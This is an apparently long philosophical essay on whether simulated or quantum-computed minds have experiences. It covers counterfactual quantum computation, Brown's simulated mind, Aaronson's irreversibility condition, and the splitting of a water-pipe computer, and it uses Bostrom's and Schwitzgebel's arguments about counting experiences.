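Hosten, Rakher and Barreiro (2006), in *Counterfactual quantum computation through quantum interrogation*, put the idea into practice. According to FQXi, their optical computer searched a set of four items for one that met a condition. It ran in half the trials. In a quarter they learned nothing, and in the remaining quarter they got part of the answer although the computer hadn't run. They also proposed a more elaborate scheme that would supposedly break the limit by giving *every* possible answer without a run, with a probability close to 1.

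The scheme places one interferometer inside another. One path of the outer interferometer is empty, and the other leads into the inner interferometer, which has the computer on one of its two paths. If the answer is 0, the computer lets the photon through unchanged, and the two inner paths cancel at the exit that leads back to the outer interferometer. So a photon that arrives at the final detector seems to have taken the empty path, without passing through the computer.

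In *The limits of counterfactual computation*, Mitchison and Jozsa reply that the two inner contributions cancel only because one of them went through the computer. One version of the scheme gives the answer 0 with a probability of 96.5%, but the part of the state in which the computer was always off has a weight of only 0.15%. In *Counterfactual computation revisited* (2006), Hosten, Rakher and colleagues concede that their scheme fails by Mitchison and Jozsa's definition, and they propose a new one that ignores routes whose contributions cancel.

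Mitchison and Jozsa object that, by this rule, the light missing from a dark band in the two-slit experiment would have gone through neither slit, although the usual explanation of the band is that light went through both. They suggest adding a register that counts runs with the answer in question. If the computer never runs, the register should make no difference. But when the answer is 0, the register prevents the cancellation and the scheme fails.

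Vaidman, in *The Impossibility of the Counterfactual Computation for all Possible Outcomes*, also rejects the argument that the photon wasn't at the computer, because the starting state and the final detection treat the empty path and the computer's path in exactly the same way. The same argument would show that the photon wasn't on the empty path either, and then it wasn't anywhere. He allows an exception for Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and the photon did miss the computer. So even in this small optical experiment, whether the computer ran can depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

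If the computer simulates a person and the answer is 0, her memories of having thought about the question would act as a tally register, so the method works only if the machine erases them completely. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* retells a joke about this by the physicist John Preskill. Engineers ask an intelligent quantum computer whether it felt itself split into many copies while factoring a large number, and it replies that it might have known before but can't remember now.

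### Brown's simulated mind

Adam Brown proposes having the computer simulate a conscious mind. Suppose a program simulates a woman deciding whether to take a job abroad. If computationalism is true, running the program normally would tell us her decision by creating someone who agonizes over it. If we put the program in the interferometer and made "yes" the protected answer, we could learn that she would say yes, with only a 2.4% chance that anyone had thought about it. Brown calls this "counterfactual cognition", as quoted by FQXi.

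George Musser, who wrote FQXi's report, describes the result as a philosophical zombie. The zombies that philosophers usually discuss go through all the processes that a conscious person does, so they would refute computationalism if they were possible. Brown's zombie goes through none of these processes, so a computationalist can agree that nobody had an experience.

The case is harder for someone who thinks that experience depends only on inputs and outputs. The apparatus as a whole takes in a question and gives the woman's answer, and it would have given her answer to a different question too. So on this view she might have had the experience of deciding, even though the program that simulates her never ran.

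#### Running only the happy outcomes

Brown's second idea uses the limit on which answers we can get without running the program. Suppose the program simulates how the woman's life would go if she took the job, and outputs 1 if the life would be sad and 0 if it would be happy. We could then usually get the sad answer without running the simulation. If we did this for 1,000 possible lives, half of them sad, with 100 passes for each, all 500 happy lives would run, but only about 12 of the sad ones would.

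Brown suggests that a creator could use the same method on whole universes. An all-knowing creator who wants a world with more good than evil apparently has to work out in advance how each possible world would go. If that means simulating each world, the creatures in the bad ones suffer anyway. With counterfactual computation, the creator could reject the bad worlds without simulating them.

Under this plan, the verdict on a life comes only at its end, so a life that counts as happy may contain years of misery, all of which would run. The computer must also undo a happy life, leaving only a single bit, so anyone who wanted the happy person to stay in existence would have to run the program again in the normal way. The happy lives also run many times during the passes, with a total weight of about 50, which might be a further benefit or might mean nothing.

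Musser wonders whether a living brain could replace the simulation in the interferometer, but this seems much less plausible. Mitchison and Jozsa stress that the computer has to avoid all dissipative processes, which leak energy and information into the surroundings. A living brain constantly gives off heat, which would leave a record of whether it had been thinking and so ruin the interference.

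#### A prediction that nobody lived through

Stuart (2021), in *Outside the Box*, describes how Patrick Hayden and Noah Shutty of Stanford University apply Brown's idea to Newcomb's paradox. In this puzzle, there are two boxes, and you can take both or only the second. The first contains \$1,000. The second contains \$1 million if a very reliable computer predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Some people argue that the computer must simulate you to make its prediction, so for all you know you are the simulation. In that case, your choice determines what goes into the second box, so you should take only that box.

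If the computer can make its prediction without running the simulation, no simulated person exists to face the choice, and this argument for taking one box fails. But in a single prediction, the computer can avoid running the simulation for at most one of the two possible answers. If that answer is "both boxes", the computer still simulates nearly everyone who would take only one, so the argument fails completely only for people who would take both anyway.

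Hayden also hopes that people could one day use simulations to foresee how their choices would turn out, without creating copies of themselves who live through the bad results.

### Whether nothing ran

In May 1998, long before Brown's talk, the physicist David Deutsch complained about talk of a computer that doesn't run. Damien Broderick posted Deutsch's comments to a mailing list under the title *Re: Counterfactual Quantum Thinkers*. Deutsch accepts the physics, which he calls ordinary and uncontroversial, but he thinks Jozsa's name for it is somewhat misleading. The method works only if a run was possible, and in his view "possible" here means that the run happens in some universes. He likewise holds that light did fall on objects photographed by this method, but in other universes.

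Deutsch is relying on the many-worlds interpretation. Elitzur and Vaidman had made the same point about their own experiment. We learn about the object in one world without touching it, but this requires touching it in another.

Jozsa replies by supposing that the computer blows up whenever it runs and gets the answer 1. In his own world he learns the answer and still has a working computer, and he doesn't care if it blows up in another world. With enough passes, he can also make the weight of the worlds where it blows up as small as he likes.

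This is a good answer if the concern is wear and tear on a computer, but not if the computer contains someone who suffers, because her pain matters even if it happens elsewhere. On the many-worlds view, Brown's method would reduce the weight of the sad lives without preventing them. With 100 passes, each pass produces a branch in which a full sad life runs. Each of these branches has a weight of about 0.025%, for a total of 2.4%. With 1,000 passes, there are ten times as many branches, but their total weight is only 0.25%.

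So more passes are better if we go by weight, and worse if we count the branches that contain someone suffering. Many-worlds theorists normally use weights to explain why some results are more probable than others, so they have a reason to use them here too. They can also point out that the number of branches depends on how finely we divide the state. But a low weight presumably doesn't make the pain feel milder to the person who has it.

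Rejecting many worlds doesn't fully answer the objection. On the traditional view, a measurement makes the state collapse to a single result. But we look at the output register only after waiting as long as a run takes, and during that time the state has a part in which the switch is on and the program goes through all its steps. Mitchison and Jozsa say that after the collapse, this part has no further physical reality or consequences. That leaves open whether it contained an experience before the collapse. To say that it didn't, we'd have to hold that only the part that survives the measurement can contain experiences, and nothing in the method itself supports that.

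Musser ends his report by suggesting that preparing the computer may already amount to running it, and that computation may depend on the machine's structure rather than on what it does. If so, Brown's zombie would be an ordinary conscious mind. But a laptop with the right program installed would also be conscious while it was switched off, which is even harder to believe than the claim that Olympia's idle copies contribute to a toothache.

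### If experience can't be undone

Aaronson discusses a version of Brown's case that he calls the Vaidman brain. A quantum program simulates your brain, and we ask it a yes-or-no question by the many-pass method. If you would say yes, we get your answer even though the program has run with only a tiny total weight. He asks whether you were conscious only in that small part of the state, or whether the whole system was conscious.

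He also asks what you would experience when the machine clears its leftover data, which a quantum program usually does by running all its steps in reverse. You might have the same thoughts a second time, or have them backward. Or perhaps you had no experience at all, since the two runs together leave everything as it was.

Aaronson suggests a condition that would answer all these questions at once. To be conscious, a system would have to constantly and irreversibly turn microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. A brain presumably does this. The Vaidman brain and the program that runs forward and then backward could not, because their designers have to prevent them from leaving such records. Aaronson jokes that nobody should take the talk seriously, and he doesn't claim to know that the condition is correct. He recommends it because it would resolve so many puzzles.

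If Aaronson is right, Brown's plan to run only the happy outcomes fails, because no life, happy or sad, would contain any experience even if it ran inside the interferometer. We could still use the quantum method to find out which lives to choose, but to make happy people we would then have to run the program outside the interferometer, on a machine that met Aaronson's condition.

The condition is hard to apply, because whether a process is irreversible can depend on what happens long afterward. Aaronson accepts that we might have to look billions of years ahead to be sure that someone is conscious now. One reader of his blog asks whether a quantum computer would suddenly become conscious if a single photon escaped from it. Aaronson replies that one photon carries away too little information to matter, which suggests that consciousness either starts at a threshold or develops gradually.

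Computationalists also can't simply add the condition to their view, because a reversible machine and an irreversible one can carry out the same computation. If only one of them is conscious, the computation isn't enough for consciousness. Aaronson goes further and excludes any system whose behavior an observer could predict, apart from well-understood random noise, from a digital description of the system. That rules out nearly all ordinary computers.

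His condition treats a reversed run differently from a Time Warp rollback. An ordinary computer that rolls back a simulated broken leg still leaves traces of the discarded run, such as the heat it gave off. So one can accept that undoing every physical effect of a pain would remove the pain, and still think the simulated woman's broken leg hurt in the discarded run.

### One step at a time

Brown's method gives a one-bit answer to a question that might take a computer billions of steps to work out. We could instead use it to find the result of the first step, write that result down, start the computer from it, and ask for the result of the second step. Neither FQXi's report on Brown's talk nor Stuart's article considers cutting up the computation this way, so the illustration that follows isn't Brown's or Hayden's.

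The simplest case is the XOR gate that combines each new input with its own previous output, because its whole state is a single bit. Suppose it runs for 1,000 steps and we can't predict its next output better than by tossing a coin. We divide the run into blocks and use the quantum method once per block to find the block's final output. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that a block doesn't run is $(p_0+p_1)/2$, which can't be more than one half.

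| Length of a block | Bits we write down | Chance that no block runs | Average share of the steps that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1 | At most 1 in 2 | At least half |
| 100 steps | 10 | At most 1 in 1,024 | At least half |
| 1 step | 1,000 | At most about 1 in $10^{301}$ | At least half |

The uncut query may avoid running anything, but it leaves no record of how the gate reached its final output. One-step blocks give us the complete trace, but hundreds of the steps almost certainly ran.

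A brain is more predictable than a coin because most neurons are silent most of the time. Suppose each of the 1,000 neurons in the toy brain from the discussion of lookup tables fires 10 times in a second. Its 1 million neuron states are then 10,000 firings and 990,000 silences. We use the method on one neuron at a time, with silence as the protected answer and 100 passes. The calculation runs for all 10,000 firings and about 24,000 of the silences, but not for the other 966,000. With more and more passes, it would eventually run for nearly every firing and almost none of the silences.

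#### The grain at which experience would come in

We now have a full record of the toy brain's activity for one second, although about 97% of the calculations behind it never ran. If experience requires every calculation to run, the toy brain had no experience during that second. But Chalmers was willing to let a lookup table replace a neuron, and a quantum query is another way of getting from the neuron's inputs to its output.

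The record also differs from a replay, because each entry helps determine how we set up the later queries. If we changed one entry, the later ones would change as the program requires. The record and the apparatus together therefore seem to meet Chalmers's condition for implementing the computation at the level of neurons. On his view, the experience should be present even though most of the calculations inside the neurons didn't run.

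The uncut query has only a question and an answer, with nothing that corresponds to individual neurons. Between that and cutting at every neuron, we could record only the signals between groups of neurons, or between regions. Someone who shares Chalmers's view would say that the experience is present once the cuts are fine enough to record the states it depends on, whatever proportion of the steps actually ran. So the dispute about grain arises here too, and the quantum method doesn't help settle it.

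This reasoning assumes that a computer can help cause the next entry without running. A computationalist can deny that, as Barnes did for Olympia, and say that each state must actively produce the next one. On that view, the causal chain breaks wherever the computer answers without running, which happens 966,000 times in our one-second record. It would be strange, though, if these gaps ended the experience, because they occur where the neuron stayed silent, and every calculation that ended in a firing did run.

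Fine cuts also come closer to meeting Aaronson's condition. An uncut query has to keep the whole simulation free of lasting records, but with one-bit steps we write down a million results for every simulated second. These records may not be the right kind, since they come from a digital program rather than microscopic fluctuations. But they are irreversible, so nobody could undo the simulated second by running the program backward.

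This limits how much suffering Brown's method could prevent. We can avoid running a sad life because we only need to know that it would be sad. Suppose instead that a happy life includes one terrible Tuesday. To simulate Wednesday, we need the woman's complete state on Tuesday night, which might be a million bits. If we ask for all of them in one query, the reasoning behind the limit still applies, so the chances of getting each possible state without running the simulation add up to at most 1. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so unless we can guess the right one in advance, the simulation of Tuesday will almost certainly run. If we work through the day in small steps instead, most of the calculations might not run, but on Chalmers's view she would still have experienced Tuesday.

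## A computer split lengthwise into two

Brown's method leaves out some or all of the run, but when a computer is split lengthwise, every step still takes place, each signal still causes the next, and the machine still responds correctly to any input. The split leaves only the number of experiences in doubt.

### Gates made of water

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's computer has pipes instead of wires. A stream of water means 1 and an empty pipe means 0. In an AND gate, two input pipes aim jets of water at each other. If both carry water, the jets collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe. A single jet flies past the cup and goes down a drain. Swapping the output pipe and the drain gives an XOR gate, because a single jet now reaches the output and colliding jets go down the drain.

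These two gates combine into a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1:

$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = 1 \text{ XOR } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

The 1 is a continuous stream. Enough NAND gates can compute any function of on-off inputs, and a valve that opens at regular intervals can serve as a clock. The computer would be huge and would probably break down often, but it could run any program that fit in its memory.

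The gates work the same way at every depth, with pipes and cups that extend straight back from the page on which a gate is drawn. A thin, rigid sheet can therefore slide in parallel to the page, halfway back, and divide every jet, cup and pipe into a front half and a back half. The sheet lies along the flow, so it doesn't block the water. Pressing a button slides the sheet into or out of the whole computer. Each half has half the water, but a thinner stream still counts as a 1.

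We can build the circuit $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } c$ this way. On the input $(1,0,1)$, the jet from $a$ misses the cup, so $g$ is 0. The jet from $c$ has nothing to collide with and reaches the output, so $y$ is 1. After slicing, the same thing happens on both sides of the sheet. We can now turn on $b$ in the front half alone, which changes the front output to 0 and leaves the back output at 1. We couldn't have done this before slicing, because the water would have mixed.

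Now suppose the computer is big enough to simulate a person in pain, and someone presses the button.

### If every run counts

The word "banana" contains six letters if we count every occurrence, and three if we count only the different letters. Philosophers call the six *tokens* and the three *types*. If each token of the computation, meaning each physical run of it, has its own experience, then pressing the button turns one pain into two, and pressing it again turns the two back into one.

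We could also slice each half again. If the pipes are 16 millimeters deep and a stream needs at least 1 millimeter of depth to work, four rounds of slicing in total give 16 pains. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit" because a simple operation creates more subjects without adding matter to the running system.

Some people may object that the total amount of experience should bear some relation to the amount of matter, but computationalists have little reason to agree. If it doesn't matter what a computer is made of, it would be odd if the amount of material mattered. It also isn't strange for the number of objects to increase without extra matter, as when someone untwists a rope into two thinner ropes. The second computer did require some preparation, since the builders had to make every pipe deep enough for two streams in advance.

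The ethical consequences are harder to accept. On this view, if the simulated person is in pain, pressing the button inflicts a second pain. If the person is happy, pulling the sheet out ends a stream of experience, which might be something like killing. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy compare it to general anesthesia, which also switches off experience and which few people consider wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the patient wakes up and the extra stream doesn't. But the merged computer keeps all the memories and plans that both halves had, so only the extra stream's future experience is lost.

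Suppose we slice a happy computer and immediately drain the back half. Letting half the water out of the unsliced computer would have had much the same result. The first method ends somebody's experience and the second doesn't, which seems arbitrary. But if we measure how much experience takes place, the two methods differ only by the moment when the back half ran alone.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also apply the problem to IIT, because it specifies a causal structure without specifying a material. Water gates can have a $\Phi$ above zero if arranged suitably, for example as a grid of XOR gates. The sheet then creates two separate systems, each with the same $\Phi$ as the original. It leaves a complete copy on each side, unlike the cuts in IIT's own test, which separate parts that do different things. Each copy therefore counts as a separate experience under IIT, so slicing would double the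 experience. That experience might have nothing to do with the simulated person, since under IIT it doesn't depend on the program.

### If only the type counts

The alternative is that there is one experience for each type of computation, however many machines perform it. On this view, pressing the button doesn't change the number of experiences, and moving the two halves to different galaxies wouldn't either, as long as they kept performing the same computation.

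The trouble starts when the halves diverge. Suppose one half receives a slightly different input, so that its simulated person sees a slightly different shade of red. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think there are three possibilities:

- Any difference at all creates a second experience. In that case, we can still multiply experiences by slicing the computer and then making a tiny change to each slice.
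- A second experience appears once the difference passes some threshold. The multiplication then happens at the threshold.
- The second experience comes in gradually. We then have to explain what a fraction of an experience is, and which half is adding it, since each differs from the other by the same amount.

So counting by type mostly postpones the problem, and it has a worse ethical consequence than counting by token. Suppose Alice and Bob are in very similar pain, each rated 8 out of 10, and Carol's pain is rated 3. If we raise Carol's pain to 8 and adjust all three people until their states are identical, counting by type leaves only one experience. Hurting Carol has then helped reduce the total suffering, by simple addition, from 19 to 8.

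### If thickness counts

A computationalist could try to avoid both results by saying that the unsliced computer already contains twice as much experience as a half-thickness one. Slicing would then divide the experience without adding to it. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, a forum post, objects that this view puts two people in the thick computer, yet if you asked it how many meals to order, it would give the same number as a thin one.

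The number of orders isn't a good test of whether a sliced computer has one experience or two, because it depends on how the outputs are connected. If the two halves share an output pipe, they also place a single order. A better objection to counting two experiences is that it implies a person simulated on a chip with thick wires would suffer more than the same person on a chip with thin ones, and a computationalist has no obvious reason to believe that.

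Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest dropping the assumption that the material doesn't matter, which means giving up computationalism. If consciousness is a pattern in a physical field, such as the brain's electromagnetic field, each half would have less energy than the whole, so slicing needn't increase the total. This proposal leaves open whether a half with less energy has a fainter experience or less of the same experience.

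### Two brains in the same state

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, a claim he calls *Duplication*. He calls the rival claim, that they have only one, *Unification*. He is counting experiences rather than people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom's ethical argument against Unification starts from cosmology. Evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification is true, every possible human experience then already exists exactly once, whatever we do, so torturing someone would add no pain to the world. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with this consequence.

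Terrible consequences may not make a view false, but Bostrom also has an argument against Unification based on evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will get 3.1 degrees even if 2.7 is right. We can still trust our reading, because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if Unification is true, a million identical experiences of reading 2.7 count as one, so accurate readings are no longer more common than mistaken ones. Anyone who believes in both Unification and an infinite universe would need another way to explain how observations can support a theory.

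Bostrom adds that if Unification is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes later. This argument is less convincing, because a defender of Unification could say that all the brains in the same state jointly produce one experience, so yours never stops contributing.

Zuboff, who wrote the story about the scattered brain, is the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until each brain consists entirely of matter from the other. Zuboff argues that if you were one of these brains, no single swap would move you across the table, yet you would end up on the other side. He concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about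 who you are, and that there can be an experience at each end of the table throughout, whichever one is yours.

### Where the second experience begins

To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom assumes computationalism and splits a wire in four steps:

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
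4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves apart.

Bostrom splits every other part of the computer in the same way. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and by step 4 the two halves already work separately, so the change from one mind to two must come at step 3, when the insulation goes in. Before then, current would have crossed the plane if something had blocked one side. Afterward, the two computers could respond differently to different inputs. Bostrom concludes that counterfactual dependence helps to determine how many minds there are. He notes that Klein's account gives the same answer, because the two sides of the wire have separate dispositions only after step 3.

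No current was flowing where the insulation was added, so the insulation is as idle as the metal between the gears in Maudlin's Olympia. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's premise that the same physical activity always comes with the same experience can't say that step 3 creates a second experience, and must hold either that there were two from the start or that there is still only one at the end. So a computationalist who counts experiences by token, and thinks the unsliced computer has one, has to accept that unused possibilities affect the *number* of experiences, even if they don't affect whether there is an experience at all.

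The claim that there were two all along implies that there were many more. With 1-millimeter layers, our 16-millimeter computer contains 136 slabs of one or more neighboring layers, and each carries the right pattern of streams. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* raises a similar problem for people. If you are a physical thing, it is hard to deny that many overlapping physical things near you have almost the same experiences as you.

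Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers what this would mean for adding up welfare. If every collection of atoms could count, the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe would give about $2^{10^{80}}$ candidates. He still counts only the systems that stand out most clearly, but admits this is a makeshift solution.

A computationalist has a better reason to ignore the slabs. Chalmers's condition requires a system to make the right transitions whatever state its parts are in. In an unsliced computer, what happens in the front half also depends on the water in the back half, so the front half doesn't meet the condition by itself. The sheet removes this dependence, which is why it creates two computers. But this reply also makes the number of experiences depend on what would happen in states the computer never enters.

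### Splitting part of the computer

Bostrom also considers two ways of doing step 3 gradually. In one, we insulate the components one at a time. If we split a single gate and rejoin the streams right after it, we have two gates where there was one, but a single gate does far too little to have an experience. As we split longer stretches of circuitry, the split stretch eventually becomes large enough that it would have an experience even if nothing else existed. At that point, Bostrom says, there are two copies of that fragment of the experience.

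If we split only the circuits that let the simulated person see red, she might have two complete experiences of red and one of everything else. This assumes that a fragment can be conscious by itself, as in Mallah's partial brain. If Mogensen's holism is right, experiences exist only as parts of a conscious whole, and splitting these circuits wouldn't produce a second experience of red.

### Gates that sometimes get it wrong

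The other way to split the computer is to insulate every component at once, but imperfectly. Bostrom models this as a device that lets each signal through with probability $P$. The halves are fully joined at $P=1$ and separate at $P=0$, but at values in between it is unclear whether there are two computers. He points out that the same difficulty arises in a simpler case, a single computer with unreliable parts.

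In his example, an AND gate gives the right output 99% of the time. A run with 1,000 gate operations then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no errors. Suppose we get such a run, so the computer goes through exactly the states a reliable one would have. Does it have the experience?

Each gate might have a reliable core and make an error only when a random device switches that core off. In that case, Bostrom thinks that the computation ran if every core stayed on. If some cores were off and the random outputs happened to be correct, the computer only mimicked the computation, like the broken brain of Marchal's Alice. But if a gate has no reliable core and is entirely random, we can't tell from a correct output whether it "really worked".

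We can make such gates gradually less reliable until their outputs are random. A perfect gate implements AND and a random one doesn't, but Bostrom finds it implausible that the whole experience disappears at some exact level of reliability. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because every gate is equally unreliable. He concludes that the experience stays the same but its *quantity* gradually falls, for example to 0.85 of a mind.

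He gives no formula for the quantity, but a simple one illustrates the idea. An AND gate that is right 99% of the time outputs 1 with probability 0.99 if both inputs are on, and 0.01 otherwise. The difference, 0.98, measures how much the inputs control the output. The formula sets the quantity of experience in a lucky run equal to this difference.

| How often each gate is right | Chance of a 1 when both inputs are on | Chance of a 1 otherwise | Quantity of experience |
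|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 92.5% | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This formula uses the reliability of a single gate. We might instead multiply the values for all the operations in the run, since each step relies on the ones before it. With 1,000 operations, each with a value of 0.98, this gives about 2 billionths of an experience. Almost all of the decline would then happen while the gates were still more than 99% reliable, and with billions of operations it would be almost sudden. Bostrom's argument requires the quantity to change smoothly but doesn't determine how fast.

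Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so either our own experiences are fractional or the brain's program allows for the failures. If a program can include an AND gate that is right 99% of the time, a computer with such gates implements that program perfectly and might have one whole experience. So we can't say what fraction of an experience a computer has until we know which program the experience requires.

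### Less pain or fainter pain

Suppose a pain that rates 10 out of 10 fades to a 3. It feels different, and the person who has it may say so. If instead the pain's quantity falls from 1 to 0.3, it still rates 10, and she still calls it agony. Bostrom says there is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. A mild pain and 0.3 of an agony would feel nothing alike, though someone who adds up suffering might treat them as equally bad.

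The subject in the fading qualia argument could also lose his experience by having less and less of it, with no change in its quality. In Chalmers's version, Joe's bright red turns to pink while he insists that it's bright. The philosopher John Searle imagines instead that the patient realizes with horror that he is going blind, and hears his own voice calmly report a red object. If only the quantity of Joe's experience falls, his red stays bright and he is right about it until nothing is left. Chalmers then can't rule out a gradual loss on the ground that Joe would be wrong about what he feels.

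Bostrom doesn't claim that this happens to Joe, and his examples give no reason to think it does, because Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. But a computationalist could apply the idea to Olympia. If idle copies of Klara help to produce the toothache, jamming a copy might reduce the toothache's quantity without changing how it feels.

It is unclear what such a reduction would mean to the person in pain. If a doctor told you that an operation would hurt as much as ever, but in a quantity of 0.3, you might not feel relieved. The comparison with two people doesn't help, because you are no better off when someone else is spared an identical pain. Yet at a quantity of zero you would feel nothing, which is better for you. Bostrom's account covers how much pain there is in the world, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer a smaller quantity of the same pain for themselves.

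### Neither one nor two

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue more generally that subjects don't have to come in whole numbers. By a "subject" they mean a bundle of experiences that occur together, as when a man tastes a cake, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood. The number of subjects might be *intermediate*, such as exactly 0.36, or *indeterminate*, with no fact about whether it is zero or one.

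Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument starts with two conscious brains that are joined one connection at a time until there is a single subject. Unless the number of subjects never changes or nobody was conscious to begin with, that number must either jump at one exact connection or pass through cases that are neither one nor two. People who insist on whole numbers need a jump in *every* possible series like this, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson know of no good argument for that. Even freezing water passes through in-between states if you look closely enough.

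Cases between one subject and many may not fit on a single scale. Suppose a computer in orbit controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. There might be one subject if the connections are tight and 201 if they are loose. Halfway between, an answer of "101" would be misleading because it suggests 101 separate individuals. It would be more accurate to describe which parts share experiences with each other.

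IIT is an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, so a tiny physical change can create or remove one. *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post about cutting a brain in half one nerve fiber at a time, suggests dropping IIT's ban on overlapping subjects for this reason. Some readers reply that small changes often have big effects, for example when one more signal makes a neuron fire. That's a fair point about a living brain, where losing one fiber could change everything that happens next, but it doesn't apply to the water computer, because both halves carry the same signals before and after slicing.

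Many people find it inconceivable that a subject could partly exist, because they think it either feels like something to be you or it doesn't. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that when we try to imagine such a case, we imagine a single, definite experience, which the case rules out. Their reply seems right, but it only removes an objection. The argument for fractional or indeterminate subjects still depends on how implausible one finds sudden jumps.

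They also consider subjects that overlap. If two aliens share only the faint sound of a distant motor, they are clearly two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only in a colored dot at the edge of vision, it seems better to say there is one subject that is slightly disunified. Always counting two overlapping bundles of experiences would mean that a single dot is enough to turn one subject into two.

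If a sheet divides only the visual circuits of a water computer, and Bostrom is right about fragments, the simulated person at the basketball game has two experiences of red and one of the roaring crowd. Each red might be experienced together with the roar, but not with the other red. We could call this one subject with two experiences of red, or two subjects who share their hearing. It may be simpler to count the experiences and leave open who has them, though the number of red experiences might be fractional if the sheet leaks.
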